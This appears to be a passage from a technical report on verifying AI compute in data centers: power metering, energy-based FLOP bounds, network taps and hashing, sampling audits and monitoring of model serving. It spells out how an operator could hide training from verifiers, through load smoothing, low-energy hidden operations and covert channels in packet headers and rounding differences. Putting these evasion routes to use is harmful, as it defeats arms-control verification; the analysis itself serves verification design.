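An alarm means that something in the building has a steady rhythm, but it may not be training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including serving requests that arrive at regular intervals and repeating a calculation unrelated to AI. Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score alone each labeled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

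Some of these patterns could also occur without a training run. A company might use a group of servers only to process prompts, or run a finished model on a large set of test questions. Both jobs can repeat the same cycle of calculation and data transfer. No power meter can distinguish two activities with the same power pattern, even if it takes more readings per second.

The hardware can also add its own periodic fluctuations to the power draw. In the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the power controller produced fluctuations at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized and their fluctuations partly cancel out, while those of a training run add up. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of known interference and discard signals at those frequencies. A verifier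 could do the same for each building, but an operator who knew the list could make a training run's power draw fluctuate at a listed frequency.

Permitted training is a harder problem because many rules would allow fine-tuning and training runs below a size limit, and their power use has a rhythm too. In the simulations, the small runs caused little trouble because together they used only a tenth of the AI power and were present when Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's alarm threshold. At a company whose largest job was a permitted training run, the detector would raise an alarm every day. The verifier would also need to estimate how much computation the run used to tell whether it was too large.

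The detector is therefore best suited to a facility where the operator has promised to do only serving. An alarm there gives an inspector good reason to ask which job was running and to check the operator's records for those hours.

### Training without a visible rhythm

The most serious practical limit is that utilities want data centers to smooth out the same power swings that the detector relies on. Cheerla cites a rule by Southern Company, a US utility, that limits fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW where a large site connects to the grid. A 21 MW swing could exceed this limit, depending on how the utility measures it. An operator complying with the rule might therefore remove much of the signal without ever having thought about verification.

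A facility can smooth its load with a battery or capacitor that charges while the chips exchange data and discharges while they calculate, so the building draws steady power from the grid. The *EasyRider* power supply turns the sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Storage doesn't slow the training, but the operator has to buy the equipment, which loses energy in each cycle and wears from charging and discharging up to once a second for months.

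A verifier can still see the load rise and fall by placing a meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage charges and discharges in step with the training. Both are easy enough if one large battery serves the building. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, and Meta's site has about 2,300 racks of GPUs, compared with 60 main switchboards. With storage in every rack, the verifier would need many more meters, much closer to equipment that the operator wants to keep private.

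Moving the meter doesn't help if the chips draw steady power. Nvidia's GB200 has a setting that keeps each GPU's power above a chosen minimum, up to 90% of its rated power. Choukse and colleagues simulated this setting on their recording of a real training job and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%. Meta smooths the load with software that gives the GPUs extra calculations when they would otherwise be waiting. Ardestani and colleagues report that this software eliminated the power swings of training on a large cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%.

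That is much smaller than the 81–93% penalty for the disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found most effective, which weakens their conclusion that hiding from a power meter carries a large penalty, at least for operators with this kind of hardware and software. However, nobody has tested their detector on Meta's smoothed power, and a rhythm too weak to matter to the grid might still be detectable. In the simulations, the detector caught every run in which the operator only raised the power of the low phases toward that of the high ones. But the simulated meter had very little noise, and a real one might not pick up the remaining rhythm.

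An agreement could require operators to declare their smoothing equipment and switch it off for occasional tests, if the utility allowed it. A verifier could also treat unusually flat power as suspicious, since ordinary serving fluctuates. Flat power would be weak evidence at a site that smoothed the power draw of all its work, so the verifier would need other information there, such as the traffic between machines.

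Developers can also weaken the rhythm by training asynchronously. The chips then don't all wait for each other at every step, so their power use doesn't rise and fall together. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for synchronized training and make no claims about fully asynchronous training. They simulated one loosely synchronized run, and their three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings. Asynchronous training can make a model less accurate or slower to learn, which gives developers a reason to avoid it, but Choukse and colleagues urge them to explore less synchronized methods to protect the grid.

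## Can electricity use show how much computation was done?

A meter records total energy, which can help show how large a training run is, unlike a rhythm in the power readings. Every operation uses some energy, so the total should limit how many operations the chips performed. In small tests where the operator wasn't trying to cheat, estimates from power have typically come within 10–15% of the true figure. The limit is much weaker if the operator wants to cheat, because the same energy can power very different amounts of computation.

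### Estimates with an honest operator

The simplest estimate needs no meter and uses the formula from the 29-day example: chips × time × peak speed × utilization. An inspector can check the first three using equipment counts, cloud bills and chip specifications, but utilization is harder to check.

Power readings can help because a busier chip usually draws more power. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured this relationship in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. Its goal was to predict power from utilization so that engineers could simulate new clusters, whereas a verifier would estimate utilization from power. A straight line fitted to each type of GPU predicted power with an average error of 3.5–13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples the chip processes at once) reduced the error to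 about 1%.

Estimating utilization from power makes the error larger, because a chip draws a lot of power even when its utilization is low. On Nvidia's A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts. If a verifier misjudged the power by 30 watts, the estimated utilization would be off by almost seven points. If the estimate was 47% instead of 40%, for example, the estimated FLOP would be off by about a sixth.

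The straight-line relationship between power and computation also fails when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 1 cut utilization from 28–44% to below 1.3%, but the GPUs still drew about 60% as much power. Developers wouldn't normally train a large model with such a small batch, but generating answers for users has a similar effect, so the verifier would need to know how much of a building's work was serving.

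A chip's or server's rated power is a poor substitute for calibration. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that servers with eight H100s each averaged no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kilowatts, even during demanding training jobs. A verifier who compared the meter reading with the rating might wrongly conclude that a busy server was idle a quarter of the time. A model based on the FLOP performed predicted power with an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for estimates from rated power.

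In another test, a researcher estimated FLOP directly from the power readings of two linked Nvidia V100s, an older type of GPU. The basic formula was:

FLOP ≈ (energy used − idle energy − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher ran 88 versions of a small training job with known FLOP counts. Two-thirds of them were used to set the constants in a formula, which then estimated the FLOP counts of the rest. The median error was 12.9%. It rose to 15.1% when the formula also used memory activity and traffic between the GPUs, and fell to 10.4% when a small neural network replaced the formula. These medians are well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for companies' own estimates, though half of the estimates had larger errors.

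The researcher then tried to fool the estimator with unusual training jobs. The most successful strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. Six-second pauses made the monitoring software count one training run as four separate jobs, each of which might have been below a threshold. These attacks were fairly mild, because all the jobs used the same 16-bit number format and the researcher excluded any strategy that more than doubled the GPU-hours. A government hiding a forbidden run would have no reason to accept either restriction.

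### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a meter if it controlled everything except the meter. They start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead power, which the chip draws whether or not it computes. If r were fixed, a verifier could calculate the number of operations by subtracting the overhead energy from the total energy and dividing by r. But r depends on how many transistors switch for each operation and at what voltage, and the operator can change both.

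| What the operator can change | Why it affects the energy per operation | Size of the effect on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Shorter numbers need less circuitry | 13.5 times |
| Values in the data | Changing a bit costs energy, so multiplying zeros is cheap | 1.9 times |
| Where the data is stored | Fetching data from more distant memory uses more circuits | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (not measured) |

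Memory had little effect because the test calculations needed little data per operation, and its effect would probably be larger for other work. The researchers estimated the voltage figure from physics because they could not control the chip's clock speed. A faster clock normally needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. If the voltage stayed the same, the energy per operation would not change, because the chip would draw more power for less time.

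Measured energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. One kilowatt-hour could therefore supply enough energy for 1.8 × 10^17 operations or for 4.6 × 10^18, about 25 times as many. Very different workloads can produce exactly the same power readings, so no improvement in the meter would make it possible to distinguish them.

### The most that an operator could hide

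Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as a number, β:

β = largest hidden computation that the meter can't rule out ÷ computation the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format

If β is 0.1, the operator might have hidden computation equal to a tenth of the chip's full capacity over the same period. β can be greater than 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

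The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The verifier would have to check the second assumption in another way, such as re-execution. Energy and spare capacity then each limit the amount of hidden work.

The energy limit comes from the benefit of the doubt that a verifier has to give an honest operator. Suppose the declared work is C operations, each of which could honestly cost anything from r_low to r_high. The verifier has to accept any total up to r_high × C plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheating operator does the declared work at r_low, keeps the overhead as low as possible, and spends the difference on hidden operations that cost r_hidden each:

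hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE₀] ÷ r_hidden

ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy. Dividing by the chip's capacity, C_max, gives the limit as a share of capacity, where h = C ÷ C_max is the share that the declared work uses:

β_energy = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_hidden × C_max)

The capacity limit is simpler. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, so at most 1 − h is left. If the hidden work runs γ times as fast as the declared work, then:

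β_capacity = γ × (1 − h)

The operator has to stay within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. More declared work lets the operator hide more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work.

On the A100, declared work in a 16-bit format cost 1.10–2.19 picojoules per operation. The cheapest hidden work used 8-bit integers, cost 0.51 picojoules, and could in theory run twice as fast. The overhead varied by 41.2 watts. With the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the limits become:

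- β_energy = 2.14h + 0.26
- β_capacity = 2 × (1 − h)

If the declared work uses 10% of the capacity, energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.47. At 90%, little time is left and β is 0.2. The worst case is at 42%, where the two limits meet and β is 1.16. The meter reading is then consistent with more hidden operations than the chip could have performed in the declared format if it had done nothing else. An operator could reach this point without declaring anything unusual, since an ordinary training run has a utilization close to 42%.

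The figure of 1.16 is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the operator can combine the declared work that uses the least electricity, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least electricity, which nobody has shown to be possible. It is also based on the chip's advertised peak speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, it would be 0.91.

They also built a working example of the cheat. An honest run performed a set of calculations on data that took a lot of energy to process, then left the chip idle for the rest of a ten-second period. A cheating run performed the same number of declared calculations on data that took less energy to process, and used the energy it saved for hidden work. The cheating run passed the verifier's energy test with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst-case β for this type of chip is therefore between 0.41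 and 1.16.

The upper figure also calls for caution because the energy figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also don't consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, the worst case falls to 0.66. That restriction makes sense for a rule about large training runs, but not for a rule about serving, because a finished model can run with 8-bit integers.

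### How a verifier could narrow the range

Kimpson and colleagues get β down to 0.059 by adding conditions one at a time. The lowest figure requires all of them:

1. The declared work ran in the declared number format. This is already part of the worst case of 1.16.
2. The verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and therefore its voltage, and where the chip stored its data. The researchers give no separate figure for this.
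3. The verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware, where the energy per operation differs by only about 0.05 picojoules. β falls to 0.34.
4. The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as running part of a real language model in the researchers' test. β falls to 0.071.
5. The chip always has a program and its data loaded, so its overhead never falls to that of a cold chip. β falls to 0.059.

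The biggest practical obstacle is finding out the clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know it, the operator could do the declared work at a different voltage from the one used in the rerun, and even a perfect rerun would leave β at about 1. The chip could send signed reports of its clock speed, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the speed. None of these methods is ready to use, so a verifier today could not get β much below 1 with a meter and re-execution alone.

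Rerunning the work also requires similar hardware. Results from four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers did not test other types of chip. If the verifier's chip and the operator's differed by 0.2 picojoules per operation, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The condition on hidden work makes a large difference but has limited support. The researchers ran one layer of a small language model, mostly in 8-bit integers, on real text. The layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. But they tested only two versions of that layer and don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. An operator would have a strong reason to look for useful computation that uses less.

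Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could reduce β to 0.030.

### What a large site could hide in a month

Kimpson and colleagues tested single GPUs and don't offer a formula for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips. As a rough extrapolation from their single-GPU results, suppose that the same values of β applied to every chip at a site with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, such as the 100,000-chip cluster. With β at 0.059, the computation left unaccounted for in 30 days would be:

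10^20 × 2.6 million seconds × 0.059 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations

| β | Hidden operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (upper limit for the worst case) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 10 days |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 28 days |
| 0.34 (with re-execution and a known clock speed) | 8.8 × 10^25 | 34 days |
| 0.059 (all conditions) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.5 months |

Even in the last row, 10^26 operations would take less than the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest sensible training run.

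The true figures for a site could be higher or lower. The researchers read the GPU's own energy counter, whereas an outside meter would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, making the overhead harder to determine. But their calculation uses only total energy, and a verifier might learn more from detailed readings over time, because chips can't vary their power draw arbitrarily.

### What this means for compute thresholds

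These estimates include every operation the chips execute, while legal thresholds count only some of them. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and calculating them again later. If they repeat the entire forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token, but the European Commission's method counts only six because it leaves out this recalculation. The method also leaves out other work that uses electricity, such as safety evaluations.

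The energy used per operation also depends on the number format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but on the A100 a 32-bit operation could use about nine times as much energy as a 16-bit one. Kilowatt-hours therefore cannot be converted into the Commission's FLOP count at a fixed rate. A building's total energy use does not show whether the chips performed 10^26 operations on one model or on twenty smaller ones.

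Power readings are still useful for checking a regulated company's estimate. If a company claimed 20% utilization when the true figure was 40%, a meter calibrated on the same chips and similar work would probably reveal the difference. The regulator would need the company's records to tell training apart from other work, but could check the total in those records against the meter readings.

Under a treaty between rivals, metering electricity alone isn't enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site this large. The problem gets worse as sites grow, because the amount of computation an operator could hide rises with the site's capacity while the limit stays the same. At a site with ten times the capacity, about the size of Abilene, an operator could hide 10^26 operations in about 20 days if β were 0.059.

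*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly predicts that verifying only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be sufficient. A verifier would also need evidence of which computations the chips performed. For a large hidden run, some of that evidence should be in the network traffic, since thousands of chips can't train one model without exchanging data.

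## What can a recording of a cluster's network traffic prove?

If network taps copy the data on every link into and out of a group of machines, the verifier can ask the operator what work produced any message that crossed those links, then rerun that work to see whether it produces the same message. A match is stronger evidence than a power reading, because very different computations can use the same amount of electricity but would almost never produce the same data. The recording can't prove anything about traffic that took another route. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

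### Where to put the taps

Most of the longer links in a data center are optical fibers. A passive splitter diverts 5–10% of the light to the verifier's equipment and lets the rest continue. The simplest type is two glass fibers fused together, so it has no software to attack and inspectors can check it under a microscope. Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which often connect the chips within a rack. Either an extra device has to read the electrical signal and send it on, which adds delay, or the maker of the network switches has to add a built-in way to copy the data.

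Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares several positions, mostly for a pod of 256 Nvidia H100s. The amount of traffic differs enormously between them. (A terabit, Tb, is 1,000 gigabits, Gb.)

| Position | What crosses the links | Traffic per pod | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers, commands, files | Under 1 Gb/s for serving | The operator can hide messages in permitted traffic |
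| Links to storage | Training data, model weights, saved checkpoints | About 3 Tb/s of tap capacity | Traffic comes in bursts, for example when machines load a model |
| Links between pods | Results that chips combine during training | Up to 205 Tb/s | There is too much data to record, so the taps have to sample it |
| Copper links in a rack | Data exchanged by chips that share one model | About 1,000 Tb/s for a rack of 72 newer GPUs | Taps need the cooperation of equipment makers |

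The figure for the edge is low because text takes up little space. Cankaya calculates that the pod could generate about 385,000 tokens a second. If each token leaves in its own 250-byte message, the pod would send out 0.77 Gb/s. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 300 Gb/s. Nobody has published how much other traffic crosses the edge of an AI data center, so Cankaya's cost estimate allows for 100 times as much.

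A verifier can't tell from the amount of traffic at a site's edge whether the site trains models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, which would cross a 300 Gb/s connection in under a minute. The verifier also has to know what the operator sent.

The links between pods are the best place to look for a large training run, because the chips have to combine their results over these links in every step. But a tap there misses traffic that stays inside a pod. For serving, the verifier can tap each pod separately. A training run may fill the whole cluster, so the verifier has to either treat the cluster as one unit or sample the traffic between pods.

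### What the taps would cost

Taps at the edge are cheap. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya estimates that the processors and optical parts would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on its Colossus 1 site.

Tapping the optical links between chips would cost an estimated $25,000 in parts for a 256-GPU pod that costs $12 million, or about 0.2% of the total cost of the data center, at the lower end, and about 1.5% at the upper end. The lower figure assumes the taps record only 0.01% of the traffic. Every link gets a splitter, but an optical switch connects one link at a time, chosen at random, to a single processor. The upper figure applies closer to the chips, where the operator may have to replace optical equipment that can't spare any light.

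Taps on the storage links would record a hash of everything. Cankaya puts their cost at 0.3–0.5% in one place and 0.6–0.75% in another. The listed parts cost $35,000–60,000 per pod, which matches the lower range. Replacing unsuitable optical equipment would add about $40,000.

At the same price per chip, the 100,000-chip cluster would cost about $4.7 billion, and taps between its chips would cost roughly $9 million to $70 million. These figures cover only parts, not installation or the guards and seals needed to stop anyone from bypassing the taps, so the real cost would be higher.

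The splitters could also make the network less reliable. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which some optical links had little light to spare. Cankaya expects that losing even half a decibel, or about 11% of the light, would cause noticeably more failures, which could delay training.

### How a fingerprint commits the operator

Sending all this traffic to the verifier would reveal the operator's secrets, so the taps send only hashes, the short codes that also protect the weights in Shavit's snapshots. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft also by Cankaya, follows the evidence from the cable to the verdict:

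1. The tap copies the traffic and computes a hash of each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data.
2. The hashes leave over a fiber with its own splitter, so the operator receives exactly what the verifier receives. Both sides note the time.
3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
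5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. The operator delivers the matching data to machines in a sealed room at its own site.
7. These machines check that the data gives the recorded hashes, rerun the work and compare the results.
8. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

SHA-256, a standard hashing method, produces a 32-byte hash from any amount of data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. To cheat, an operator would need two versions of the traffic with the same hash, one to send and one to show the inspectors. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts. A specialized Bitcoin chip can try about 200 trillion hashes a second, and a million of these chips would still need more than 50 billion years.

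Nobody can work backward from a hash to the data, but a verifier can guess the data and check whether each guess has the same hash, which is easy for very short messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that contains only one token of a model's answer. If the model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, a verifier could hash every possible message in advance and look up each recorded hash.

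Longer messages solve the problem. If each token has about 1,000 plausible successors, one Bitcoin-mining chip could try every likely sequence of almost seven tokens in a month. The researchers recommend at least ten tokens per message, or about one hash per 100 packets. Users would hardly notice answers arriving ten tokens at a time.

The operator also has to store a lot of data. For 100,000 GPUs serving at full capacity, the researchers calculate an upper limit of 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. Most of this data is repeated formatting around each token, so the operator could reduce it greatly. If the operator deletes data that the verifier later asks for, it fails the check.

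The worst weakness of company records is that an operator can leave a job out of a log. A traffic recording addresses this because the operator can't remove the job's traffic from the list of hashes that the verifier already has.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose 1% of the operator's records are false. A record picked at random then has a 99% chance of being true, and the chance that 300 independently picked records are all true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

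1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

| Share of records that are false | 100 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, so detecting the same percentage of false records at a larger site takes no more work. But 1% of a larger site is more computing power. If every record covers the same amount of computation, 1% of the 100,000-chip cluster would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, while 1% of a site as large as Abilene would take a little over nine months. A verifier at a site that large might want to find false records even if they made up just 0.1% of the total, which takes about 3,000 samples.

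The arithmetic can be badly misleading if the records cover different amounts of work. An operator could describe a month of forbidden training in one record and ordinary serving in millions of others, and 300 random samples would almost certainly miss the training record. The verifier should divide the work into pieces of similar size or make larger pieces more likely to be sampled.

The formula also assumes that the check detects every false record. If it detected only half of them, and 1% of all records were false, an audit of 300 samples would have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. The check could also reject true records. If it rejected one in 1,000, an honest operator would have a 26% chance of failing an audit of 300 samples. A memory error or a software bug could cause such a rejection, so both sides need to agree in advance how they will investigate a mismatch.

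Between pods, the tap samples random moments of traffic instead of records. Recording 0.01% of the traffic over the 29-day run would capture about four minutes of each pod's communication. Hidden training that exchanged data throughout the month would almost certainly appear in the sample, but the verifier would still have to recognize it. The data is a stream of numbers that means little without labels, so Cankaya wants the operator to label each transfer with its job, training step and model layer. Baker and colleagues consider it an open research problem to confirm from the traffic between accelerators that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed.

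### Whose machines do the checking?

The machines in the sealed room handle the operator's data and produce the verifier's evidence, so neither side will accept a machine that the other built. *A system overview* proposes at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts match, so each side has to trust only its own system. The systems could fit in as few as three racks, which are much easier to guard than a data center.

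Even a government may not fully trust the powerful accelerators it needs for the reruns. Cankaya's solution is to have a small, simple computer give the accelerator the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed result, then compare that result with the accelerator's. An accelerator with a hidden flaw can't copy an answer it never received, so the easiest way to pass is to do the calculation.

This arrangement is promising, but it fails if the systems share a flaw, so they need different chips, suppliers and software. A verifier's machine could also be set up to leak secrets by causing disagreements, since each disagreement can carry one bit of information. Cankaya suggests a limit on disagreements, after which inspectors investigate.

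Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem and have developed devices that measure a warhead but show only whether it passes. According to *A system overview*, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for this purpose that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. That is a good reason to compare several machines instead of waiting for one that everyone trusts.

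### When the rerun gives a different result

A rerun may not match the recording exactly, even if the operator is honest. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. Occasionally the difference changes which token a model outputs, and then the rest of the answer changes too.

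If the verifier accepts small differences, the operator could use them to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a careful statistical check would let the operator hide about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that all the GPUs are busy and the operator controls every answer. The researchers expect this to be by far the largest leak remaining in their design.

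The best remedy is to make the rerun exact. The operator would record the type of chip, the model weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Software can then reproduce the original order of the additions, even on other hardware. Cankaya has shown this with a model of 4 billion parameters, but the program is a proof of concept and hasn't been optimized for speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has also released software that gives identical results for any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed.

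These examples all concern serving. In training, the operator can't store all the traffic between pods, and Cankaya considers bit-for-bit reproduction more speculative than in serving. The taps could keep the sampled data instead of a hash, which would allow for small differences in the reproduced traffic but leave sensitive data inside the taps.

### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

Besides its message, a packet has a header with fields that the sender can choose freely. For example, a computer can signal a zero or a one by picking connection number 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, this can send about 10 megabytes a day. An operator can also send signals through the timing or order of the packets.

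Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to remove these signals at the edge of the site. It replaces the free fields with random values and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. If either side controlled the random values, it could hide its own signals in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Splitters before and after each step let both sides check that the gateway follows the rules.

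The gateway doesn't change the prompts that users send, so an operator could still hide instructions in them. The operator could also leak information by faking hardware failures, at a rate the researchers estimate to be roughly 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow to steal a model, but a hidden job might produce a useful result only a few words long. To rule out such a job, the verifier would also need evidence from inside the cluster.

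### Encrypted traffic and untapped links

Encryption is usually manageable. The tap records a hash of the encrypted data, and the operator keeps the key and delivers it to the sealed room later. The exception is confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents even its owner from accessing the key. Nvidia plans to extend this feature to more of its links, but Cankaya notes that Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt the links between their accelerators.

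This is in some tension with the suggestion by Harack and colleagues that states could use confidential computing and network recorders together. If the hardware deletes a key that the operator never had, nobody can explain the recorded traffic. The operator could leave the tapped links unencrypted, or a tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the data as it passes, which would add complexity and some delay.

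Work that never crosses a tapped link is harder to deal with. Cankaya warns that Nvidia's planned racks of 576 GPUs could train a current frontier model without sending data between racks. This seems unlikely for a run of 10^26 FLOP, because 576 of the example's chips would need almost 14 years, and even chips ten times as fast would need more than 16 months. Google's pods are a bigger concern because they can contain over 9,000 TPUs, and that many of the example's chips would finish the run in less than 11 months. The special optical links inside these pods are also particularly hard to tap.

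The operator would still have to get training data in and the finished model out. Taps at the edge and on the storage links should record both, provided the storage is outside the pod and there is no other way out. The second condition depends on physical security, because a 1-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive that someone could carry out.

Accidental signals are much less dangerous. Researchers have sent data through the radio waves that a computer's memory gives off, at about 1,000 bits a second over 3 meters. At that speed, sending a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years. Inspectors could reduce such signals with jammers, shielding and power-line filters.

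### Inspecting the building and wiping the machines

*A system overview* relies on guards and cameras to watch who enters the data center and which devices they touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors would occasionally remove splitters and other parts at random and examine them in a laboratory, but they would not need to examine the circuits of every chip.

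Even if an inspector finds no hidden cable, the operator might have loaded a secret model before the taps were installed. To remove it, the verifier can fill all of a machine's memory with random data, which no program can compress, and then ask for the values at random positions within a strict time limit. If the machine returns the correct values in time, it has no room left for anything else, and the operator would have to send any secret model past the taps to load it again.

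The time limit matters because another computer could store some of the random data and pass on the answers. *A system overview* notes that nobody appears to have shown that a network device can use the delay to identify which of two neighboring servers holds the data. Until someone does, inspectors would have to disconnect each machine while they wipe it.

Wiping can also be slow. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey reports first experiments on H200s and estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow to write to. Without the disks, wiping a GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes. If inspectors wiped every machine once a week, wiping would take up about 14% of the machines' working time with the disks and 0.4% without them. Skipping the disks makes sense only if the operator removes them or the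 verifier checks them another way.

### What engineers have built so far

Frankfurt's stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because regulators require precise records of trades. These devices can handle the speeds expected at the edge of an AI data center. However, a government trying to defeat the recorder would have more resources than traders do.

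The gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation that processed about 39 million bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' worst case for 100,000 GPUs is about 320 billion bits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They don't consider speed the main obstacle, because other researchers have removed hidden signals from traffic at 100 billion bits a second with a programmable switch, and an operator could install many gateways side by side. But the simulation doesn't show whether the combined design can withstand an attack. Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs testing, and expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

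Less is certain about taps inside the data center. Amodo Design is still studying whether splitters work at the speeds of the newest optical links. Supply could also be a problem, because sampling the traffic between pods requires one optical switch per pod. If the world has the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, as Cankaya expects from Epoch AI's figures, it would need about 390,000 switches, compared with the roughly 10,000 that manufacturers shipped in 2023.

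Cankaya therefore proposes starting with taps at the edge, adding taps on the storage links within a year, and tapping the links between pods over several years. In the meantime, a verifier could record what entered and left a site but would have little direct evidence of the training inside it.

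## Can monitoring establish which model is served, and for what?

Users' prompts and the model's answers cross the edge of a site, where taps cost least. A verifier could therefore start checking how an operator serves its models well before anyone can tap the links between pods. But the verifier couldn't tell from a recording of prompts and answers alone which model wrote the answers, or what happened to them afterward.

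### What a rule on serving might require

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Developers would register a hash of every saved version of a model with an independent body. Operators could run only models on an approved list, for example those that had passed a standard set of safety tests, even for a company's internal use. Another list would ban certain uses of approved models, such as fraud, covert influence campaigns, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear technology for people without clearance. An agreement to slow AI development might also limit how much a company uses its models for its own research, or forbid it to train new models on their outputs.

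Even if a perfect sensor showed that the 100,000-chip cluster had done only inference for a month, that wouldn't establish whether the operator had followed any of the rules. The chips do much the same work whether they run an approved chatbot or its untested successor, whether they serve millions of customers or AI agents working on the company's next model, and whether the answers go to people's screens or into a training set.

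### Training that consists mostly of inference

The use of outputs for training is especially hard to monitor because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task:

1. The developer gives the model a task with a result that software can score, such as a math problem or a program that has to pass tests.
2. The model generates many attempts.
3. Software, or another model, scores the attempts.
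4. A training step changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
5. The new weights go to the machines that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Only step 4 changes the weights. Step 2 is ordinary inference, and so is step 3 if a model does the scoring.

A rough calculation shows how much of the work can be inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model generates *n* attempts for each one it learns from, then:

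generation's share of the operations = 2*n* ÷ (2*n* + 6)

The share of chip time is larger because chips often wait for memory while they generate text. The last column assumes 10% utilization for generation and 40% for training.

| Attempts generated for each one used | Share of operations | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% |
| 4 | 57% | 84% |
| 10 | 77% | 93% |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements at a company. In the last row, about 7,500 chips are enough to train on the attempts that 100,000 chips generate. If the two groups were in different buildings, a verifier who treated the larger group as a serving site would miss most of the computation that the European Commission's method counts as training.

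### Signs that a serving site is part of a training run

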